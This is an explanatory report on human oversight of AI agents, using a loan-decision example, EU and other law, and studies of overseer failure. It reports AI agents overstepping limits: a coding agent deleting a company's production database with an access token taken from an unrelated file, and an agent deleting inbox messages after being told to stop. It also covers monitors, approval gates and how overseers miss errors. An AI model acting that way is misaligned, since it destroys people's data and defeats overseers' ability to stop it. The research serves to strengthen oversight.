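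Birch's employees carry out defined duties of care. They test every update, compare results for men and women, and can stop the agent. But the agent often fails to find the credit histories of people who have changed their surnames, so it refuses many recently married women who would have repaid. The effect is too small to show up in the comparison of men and women, and the employees have no reason to suspect it. Like Ash, Birch answers only to itself. Its AI is responsible, but it treats these applicants unfairly, and they cannot make Birch answer for this treatment.

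Cedar's AI is accountable, but neither ethical nor responsible. A regulator inspects Cedar, courts hear claims against it, and its chief executive must explain its conduct to both. But its agent lends to many people who cannot afford the repayments, and no employee has a duty to prevent this. When borrowers complain, Cedar explains itself and pays whatever a court orders, and the agent keeps lending as before.

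Ash's agent needs no correction, but Ash must give somebody the duty, time and authority to check it. Birch has to change how its agent matches records and reconsider the refusals. Hiring more people to run the same tests would not help. Cedar must stop making unaffordable loans and put someone in charge of preventing them. A better complaints form would do little for Cedar's borrowers. Ash and Birch also need an outside body that can hear applicants. At Birch, that body might have uncovered the fault, because the refused women knew something about themselves that the employees had not thought to test.

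Ash is the hardest case to accept. Running an unchecked agent on thousands of people is arguably wrong even if its decisions turn out well, and ethical AI covers how people use a system as well as what the system decides. On that view, Ash fails all three labels. This objection is fair, and it suggests that "ethical" in its widest sense already includes some duties of care. But the objection is to neglect rather than unfair decisions, and the remedy is still to assign somebody to check the agent.

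### Four blanks in "human control"

A promise of human control doesn't specify which humans have the control, what they control, by what power, or for whose benefit. The labels "ethical", "responsible" and "accountable" suggest different answers.

| | Ethical AI | Responsible AI | Accountable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which humans? | Whoever chooses the lender's values, usually its board | Named employees | Applicants, regulators and courts |
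| Over what? | The standards that the agent's decisions must meet | The agent's daily operation and updates | The lender's conduct |
| By what power? | Setting goals and limits, and rejecting an agent that breaks them | Testing, changing, delaying or stopping the agent | Demanding an explanation, a new decision or compensation |
| For whose benefit? | Everyone the decisions affect | The people to whom the lender owes care | People the agent has harmed or might harm |

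Ethical AI requires the least human involvement once the agent is running. An agent that reliably followed the right values could meet the label even if nobody could interrupt it. Moor's case for removing the override from very safe driverless cars relies on the same idea. Responsible AI needs people who can intervene, because an employee cannot carry out a duty to prevent harm without some power over the agent. Frimpong points out that companies often spread AI governance across engineering, legal, compliance and product teams, which makes it unclear who is accountable. A lender that did this could find that every team may comment on an update but none has the authority to block it.

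Accountable AI does not require anyone to have power over the machine. The tribunal in the Air Canada case, for example, had power over the airline but not over its chatbot.

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, analyses the public AI disclosures of 2,972 companies. It reports that 40% disclosed board or committee oversight of AI, but only 12.4% disclosed a policy to ensure that a human oversees the systems. A company with board or committee oversight but no such policy could truthfully advertise "human oversight", and customers might take that to mean that a person checks their case. Some companies may have policies that they do not publish, so the 12.4% figure probably understates how many have one.

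Companies seem to find general values easier to publish. Thomson Reuters reports that 48% of an earlier sample of 1,000 companies disclosed AI strategies or guidelines. Of the companies with a strategy, 71% (about a third of the whole sample) included principles such as "ethical", "safe" or "trustworthy".

### When one group's control weakens another's

Control is relative to who holds it, as Chin and colleagues argue, and in lending one group's control can weaken another's.

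Suppose the lender's employees can change the agent every night. They can then fix the payslip fault within a day of finding it, as responsible AI seems to demand. By the time the nurse complains three weeks later, they have replaced the agent a dozen times and deleted the old versions, and the current one reads the payslip correctly. The lender replies that it cannot reproduce the error. The lender also wrote the refusal letter and holds the only log of the agent's actions, so the nurse has little evidence to show a court.

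Giving outsiders more power has drawbacks too. If a regulator had to approve every change and took 20 working days each time, the agent would misread another 3,000 weekly payslips before the lender could install a repair it had ready. Employees' power can also conflict with the lender's values. An employee who may override any of the agent's decisions can correct the one about the nurse, but can also refuse someone out of prejudice after the agent has fairly approved the loan.

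The lender can avoid much of this. It could let employees repair the agent immediately, as long as they keep every old version and its log, report the change to the regulator and reopen the refusals that the fault caused. It could also let employees turn a refusal into an approval freely but require a second signature for the reverse. But each rule takes some power from the employees or their managers, so the lender cannot give every group as much control as possible.

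No such compromise is possible if the regulator wants the agent stopped today and the employees believe that stopping it would do more harm by leaving 10,000 applicants without a decision. Both sides are human and want to protect applicants, but only one can have the final word. A policy that requires "human control" does not settle the disagreement unless it specifies which side decides.

### Whether more control is always better

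Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, questions the usual assumption in discussions of AI that control is good and losing it is bad. He suggests first asking who is controlling whom or what. Self-control is often good, perhaps even for its own sake, while controlling another adult is usually wrong. He separates five aspects of control: whether a thing follows someone's values or instructions, how well that person understands it, and whether they can monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. Different people may hold different aspects. In the loan case, the provider may understand the model best, the overseers monitor it, and the board sets its goals, while applicants have none of the five.

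More direct control can also make a system more dangerous. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop and it obeys in the middle of a motorway. Similarly, if a sales manager who was behind target told a loan agent to approve everyone, borrowers would be safer if the agent had a limit that the manager could not lift.

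Nyholm is mainly concerned with humanlike robots. He argues that complete control over a machine that resembles a person can symbolise control over people, even if the machine has no moral status, but that giving up that control may be unsafe. This worry barely applies to software that sends emails about payslips. His positive proposal is more relevant to business. He suggests that when an organisation acts through an AI system, keeping the system under control can be a form of organisational self-control, and so a virtue.

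But the lender's agent acts on other people, and calling the lender's command of it "self-control" leaves them out. A predatory lender could have plenty of self-control in this sense. Nyholm partly answers this objection by noting that Kant considered self-control unconditionally good only when it accompanies a good will. On that view, we still have to ask which values the lender's control serves.

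According to Chin and colleagues' summary, Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want considerable but not complete control over AI. If the lender had to dictate the agent's every step, it would gain little from having one. Vacek also denies that controlling another person is wrong by default. An employer may insist that employees do their work properly but may not interfere with their religion, because the employer's authority covers only their role.

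This correction is sensible, but "considerable" has to be defined for each use. For the lender, it might mean being able to stop the agent within a minute and repair a known fault within a day. The comparison with employment also limits the lender, whose role entitles it to decide whom to lend to, but not to be the only judge of whether a refusal was unfair. An employer's authority is easier to accept when employees can complain to someone else or take the employer to court, and the nurse needs a similar way to challenge the lender.

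## What the law counts as effective human oversight

A law that requires human oversight, unlike a company's promise of it, has to describe oversight in terms a court can apply. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in doing this. Article 14 requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used to assess people's creditworthiness. However, the Act does not define "effectively", and most of the work of interpreting it remains to be done.

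### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. The overseer must have causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to see a risk and know what would reduce it. The overseer must also have self-control, which is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

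An employee at the lender lacks epistemic access if they see the agent's income estimate but not the payslip. They lack self-control if their attention drifts after six hours of near-identical files, and they may lack fitting intentions if their bonus depends on how many files they close.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the risk, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An employee who could easily have stopped the nurse's refusal and did not care is therefore responsible but not effective. Competence is not on the list because it matters only as a means to meeting the conditions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and calling someone effective means they are effective enough for the use in question. How effective they must be remains an open question.

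### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14(4), which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists five things a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do.

Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The lender's ten overseers would need to know the agent's 15% error rate on weekly payslips, not just the overall 1.5%. Article 13 helps by requiring the provider's instructions to state the expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", the performance for specific groups of people. But a provider might argue that people paid weekly are not such a group.

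Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An employee who has watched the agent handle 200 files correctly has some reason to skim the next one, which may be the nurse's. The Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of this tendency, but a person can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. Sterz and colleagues think the point is out of place because it singles out one psychological problem and omits others, such as exhaustion and low motivation.

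Point (c) is the ability to interpret the output correctly. A 7% chance of default means that about seven in 100 similar applicants would default, so an overseer who reads it as a judgment of this applicant's honesty has misunderstood it. But Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14(4) doesn't mention the system's input. An employee could interpret "monthly income too low" correctly and still miss the error about the nurse, which shows only on the payslip. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring specifications for the input data, again "when appropriate".

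Under point (d), overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, or to override or reverse its output. The lender's employees could stop using the agent for weekly payslips or reverse a single refusal. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, but an unattractive option still counts. If the lender requires a written report for every override but not for letting a decision stand, its employees keep their causal power but have a reason not to use it.

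Point (e) requires a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a factory robot, a safe state usually means standing still. A loan agent stopped partway through its work may have answered some applicants and read only part of other applicants' documents. In a sensible safe state, the system would hold every unsent decision and payment and warn applicants of a delay. It would not be safe for a stop to turn every unfinished application into a refusal.

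All five points concern what overseers can do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and none requires anyone to review an individual application. Article 14(5) does require human confirmation, but only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators evidently could have required a similar step for credit decisions and chose not to. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch is enough. The lender could let decisions go out after a two-hour veto window, provided its overseers can actually use the veto.

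### Competence, authority and support

Article 14 mostly binds the provider, but Article 26 binds the lender as deployer and requires it to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Ten employees with less than half a minute per file might have the training and formal authority, but they probably lack the necessary support if the lender expects them to judge every case. However, the Act does not mention time, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The lender would have a better defence if the ten confirmed pay periods and audited a sample.

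Several other duties would bear on the nurse's case:

- The lender must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to decide about them or to help it decide.
- It must keep the agent's logs for at least six months where it controls them, so a complaint after three weeks would find the record still there. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial services law requires.
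- If it has reason to think that the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A regulated financial institution meets the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.
- Before first use, it must assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights, describe its oversight and complaint arrangements, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Most private firms are exempt from this duty, but those that use AI to judge creditworthiness are not.

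A lender can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a firm takes on the provider's obligations if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A lender that bought an ordinary office agent and used it to decide loans would have to build the five abilities itself.

### Not yet in force

None of these high-risk duties applies to the lender in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the loan agent. According to its recitals, the duties were delayed because the technical standards and the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance were late.

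A system already on the market or in service by the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could start using its agent in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it made no such change. This gives firms a reason to leave a design unchanged, even a faulty one, and it is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change.

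Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty, which is to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the amended rule requires no specific outcome. For now, the AI Act requires the lender to help its overseers learn about AI but not to give them the authority to stop the agent.

### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

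European data protection law has covered automated refusals for much longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the article clearly covers the nurse's case.

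Article 22 still allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the lender relies on a contract or on consent, the nurse has at least the right to put their side, to contest the decision and to have a human step in. The nurse can use these rights, whereas Article 14 gives abilities to the lender's staff.

Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee signed 1,000 decisions a day without reading them, those decisions would still be solely automated.

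In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores and sells them to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. Had the court accepted this argument, neither firm might have had to explain the score, since the agency would not have decided anything and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

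For the lender in the example, this means an employee's final signature does not necessarily remedy an earlier automated decision. If the provider ran the scoring as a service and the lender's employees nearly always followed the score, the provider could itself be making decisions under Article 22. It is hard to say when reliance is strong. If employees accept 99% of the agent's refusals, they may be deferring to it, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. The lender could tell which only by checking what employees did in the cases where the agent was wrong.

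### California and Singapore

California's privacy agency set a more exact test in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, completed in 2025. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this test, a business that uses the technology for significant decisions, such as those about lending, must notify people and generally let them opt out or appeal to a qualified human. Businesses already using the technology this way have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

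A lender whose team signed everything would fail this test. But the rules may not apply to it, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. That exemption probably includes much of the information in a loan application.

Human involvement exempts a decision from the stricter requirements of both the GDPR and the Californian rules. Firms that want to avoid those requirements therefore have a reason to overstate human involvement. Article 14 gives them less reason to do this, because a high-risk system needs oversight however many people take part in its decisions.

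Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by a government agency in January 2026, is voluntary but written specifically for agents. It advises firms to limit an agent's access to tools and data beforehand, to make named people accountable, and to choose checkpoints at which a human must approve an action, especially if the action is high-stakes or hard to undo. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether the approvals still work. At the lender, a large payout would be a natural checkpoint, but a refusal is easier to overlook because it looks reversible.

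### What directors must oversee

American company law addresses oversight by boards of directors. In *Caremark* (1996), a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, considered whether directors are liable when employees break the law without the board's knowledge. Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted a test under which directors breach their duty if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, the claimant must show bad faith.

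Such claims rarely succeed, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let shareholders sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk for a company that makes only food.

A lender's board that let an agent decide every loan and never asked for a report would take a similar risk. But a board that received a monthly report with the 1.5% figure would probably be safe, even if the directors drew badly wrong conclusions from that average. Directors owe this duty to the company, so if shareholders win, any damages normally go to the company and not to the nurse.

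### What the tests leave out

| | Power to change the outcome | Access to the facts | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Mostly, with little on inputs | Partly, through automation bias and "support" | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, under the 2018 guidance | Yes, under the same guidance | No | No |
| California | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes, at checkpoints | Partly | Partly, through automation bias | No |
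| *Caremark* | Assumed, since boards have it | Yes, through a reporting system | No | Only by ruling out bad faith |

Sterz and colleagues think the powers the AI Act gives overseers to override and stop a system also reflect the need for self-control. This seems doubtful, because a stop button doesn't help an employee who is too tired to notice that they should press it. The Act doesn't limit how long a person may oversee an agent without a break.

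The gap is widest on intentions. An employee who reverses the agent's approvals out of prejudice has every ability listed in Article 14(4). Sterz and colleagues explain that the Act regulates what people do, with good reason, since a regulator can inspect a log more easily than a motive. Other laws also prohibit the discriminatory refusal itself. Still, the lender controls much of what shapes its overseers' motives, including their bonuses, and a regulator could inspect those influences.

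The work itself also affects motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the system decides, contact with other overseers, and a sense that they were contributing. Their responses suggest that the "necessary support" in Article 26 could sensibly cover job design as well as training, although they come from a short exercise and do not show that happier overseers catch more errors.

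### Measuring the harm that oversight prevents

Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from a system. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This would help with an illegible payslip but not with the nurse's, which the agent misread without detecting a problem. Error detection requires a person to spot the mistake. Synergy also requires them to leave correct outputs unchanged, and to do both well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

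The last requirement matters because overseers make mistakes too. Suppose the agent misreads the pay period on 150 of the day's 1,000 weekly payslips. Employees check all 1,000 and correct 135 of the errors, but wrongly change 17 of the 850 payslips that the agent read correctly. This leaves 32 errors, 79% fewer than before. If the lender reported 152 interventions as its measure of oversight, it would count the 17 new errors as successes.

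Measuring oversight by the harm it prevents also has a drawback. If the provider repaired the agent completely, the same employees would score zero because they would have no harm left to prevent, even though they would be as ready as before for the next fault. So a firm also has to test what its overseers would do if something went wrong.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to test compliance. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that there is a stop button and that someone has told the overseers about automation bias. This takes little effort, but the lender's team could pass without ever catching a misread payslip. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while a tester records whether they notice its errors and override them correctly. This requires people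 trained in such studies, the results may not carry over to another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing empirically where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

The lender could run a small version of the empirical test by adding 50 files with known payslip errors to a month's work. If the team caught 40 of them, or 80%, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. With 500 files and the same detection rate, that range would narrow to about 76% to 83%. Each of the ten employees would see only about five of the 50 files, far too few to tell a careful employee from a careless one.

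Payslips are also the easy case, because the lender knows the right answer. To plant an "unfair refusal" in the same way, it would first have to decide which measure of fairness to use, and it cannot plant a fault that nobody has thought of yet.

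## What experiments and incidents show about human overseers

Long before today's AI, psychologists doubted that people could reliably supervise a machine that is usually right. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) examined operators who monitor automated industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. When little happens on a display, even a motivated operator cannot keep watching it for much more than half an hour. Operators who no longer run the plant by hand also lose the skill they will need when the machine fails. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

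In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict how criminal defendants would behave before trial or whether borrowers would repay their loans, and showed some of them an algorithm's estimate. The estimates generally made their predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and they relied on the algorithm no more when it was right than when it was wrong. They also showed racial bias in how they used its advice.

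These participants were not loan officers, and the algorithm only gave them a number. Later experiments with professionals and AI agents show several distinct ways an overseer can fail.

### Detecting errors

The errors that matter most to an overseer often look like success. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

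Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it. This doesn't prove that looking longer would have helped, because repairing a defect also takes time.

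A misread payslip is also a silent defect, since the agent produces a plausible income and a refusal that looks in order. The lender's ten auditors would see about 60 misread payslips a week in the 8% of files they read. If they noticed 39% of them, they would find about 23, enough to reveal the fault. But 39% is an average, and participants repaired 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. If misread pay periods are as easy to overlook as the defects in the second task, the auditors would notice about five a week and might dismiss them as unrelated slips.

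A fuller record of the agent's work may not help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser and lists each step it takes. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm worked with the agent on three tasks, and together they got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. They did worst at calculating what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, getting ten of 12 attempts wrong. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although it had added only two.

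The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a 12-person test, participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy hardly changed, though a test this small could easily miss a modest gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

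The lender's log could reassure an overseer in the same way, because opening the payslip, calculating a monthly income and comparing it with the cutoff is a reasonable process even when the calculation is wrong.

### Resisting the machine's suggestion

Overseers can also follow bad advice or reject good advice even when they have the facts. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both possibilities on 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

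First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of the return on a loan to give back to the lender. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, either alone or with recommendations from one kind of model, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned those using the generic models that relying on them might lead to discrimination.

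Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. They favoured women when deciding without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet they did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two results are compatible, because a slight influence on each choice can still change the outcome for a whole group.

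The same reviewers can thus make a fair system less fair and fail to correct an unfair one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own prejudices. Their analysis shows that these prejudices had the same influence with an AI as without one, so the AI did not make them worse. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The lender could give its staff that guidance, but it could not expect them to resist an unfair policy it had chosen itself.

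Research on other tasks has found similar results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate this finding when they summarise it as teams doing worse than either alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to worsen the result. Losses were typical of decision-making tasks, and results were better on tasks that involved creating something.

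The experiments in that review date from 2020 to 2023, before today's AI agents. As AI improves, people will outperform it on fewer cases, so their changes may do harm more often. This is a reason to ask which decisions an employee can improve, but not a reason to remove the lender's overseers, because the comparison covers only average accuracy and leaves out the value of being able to stop a system that has gone wrong.

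### Staying attentive

AI agents that ask permission before they act have produced a large record of how people respond. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's agent for writing software, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

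The company's experiment is better evidence. It paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the reviewer would have allowed.

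Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which would make many people less careful. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may also have been hastier than the others to begin with. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, still only hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests accumulate. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve a plainly dangerous action, but weaker evidence of how often professionals do so on their own systems.

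People also supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, they change from a gate to a switch. This is sensible if they notice when something goes wrong, which is hard with a silent defect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep a project moving, so growing trust may not be the only cause of the change.

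Setting rules beforehand might help, because people would have fewer requests to answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

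The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, and the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. Yan recruited some of the rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes this comparison somewhat less secure. Members of the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Participants in every group still reported a strong sense of control, so the lender would learn little about the agent's errors by asking its overseers whether they felt in control.

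Some users avoid permission requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to weaknesses in users' review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

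In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. Its founder, Jer Crane, says the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Even an alert overseer could hardly have understood and stopped an action that fast. A token without permission to delete, or a compulsory delay, would have prevented the deletion. Telling the agent to be careful is a weaker safeguard. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

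Inattention can also be built into a job. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system compared the diagnosis with the treatment and flagged mismatches, and a doctor signed the rejections. A former Cigna doctor described signing them in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

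Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, that nobody is denied care because the review takes place after treatment, and that the software is a simple code-matching tool that does not use AI. These points bear on how much harm the system did, although a patient whose claim is rejected may still have to pay the bill. They do not explain how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. At that rate, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours of doctors' time. If the software was as simple as Cigna says, the case also shows that doctors can sign off on decisions without meaningful review even when the software is not sophisticated. The doctors had the training and authority to refuse, but the process gave them no occasion to use either.

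Boredom may reduce attention more slowly. The eight university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months called reviewing an AI assistant's conversations "tiring" and "boring", and mentioned the task less and less at their weekly meetings. They found the workload manageable but complained about the task's purpose, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Nobody had settled how the assistant should behave, and one tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Only one tutor reported becoming more capable at the task between the fifth and ninth weeks, but nearly all did after the researchers changed the interface and updated the assistant using the tutors' comments. The study measured how the tutors experienced the work and did not count the errors they missed, so it cannot show that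 bored tutors were worse overseers.

### Keeping the skill

Even a rested and willing overseer may have forgotten how to do the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at doing it, gathering evidence and questioning conclusions, so they become less able to judge what the agent produces. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, messages and tool calls faster than anyone can review them.

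Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, training on their approvals will favour fluent, confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careless approval even more likely. This could happen without anyone intending it. But it remains a prediction, since they do not demonstrate it in a system in use.

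The evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports from programmers and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but lower connectivity during a task does not show that someone has lost an ability. Evidence from medicine is more direct. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain the decline.

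Much of this research is also about people who use AI to do their own work, which may differ from overseeing an AI. An employee who audits the lender's agent by reading whole files gets plenty of practice at reading payslips, but one who only clicks "approve" gets none. An employee who joins after the lender starts using the agent may never learn to read them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that developers and firms using agents could adopt. An overseer could record their own recommendation before seeing the agent's. The agent could request approval only where human judgement matters, and group related actions so that a person can assess them together. Firms could rotate staff, enforce breaks, stop rewarding staff for the number of approvals they give, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Firms could also plant known errors, called canaries, and give overseers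 who miss one a break or further training.

If the lender's ten overseers each spent four hours a week deciding applications unaided, at six minutes a file, they would complete 400 applications a week in total. This would keep them in practice and give the lender human decisions to compare with the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of their other remedies have drawbacks. Timing people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and once staff know that short reviews look bad, they can leave a file open while doing something else. Early evidence also suggests that people may dislike systems designed to stop them over-relying on AI. Mitchell and colleagues draw their remedies from earlier research and do not test them all together on overseers of agents.

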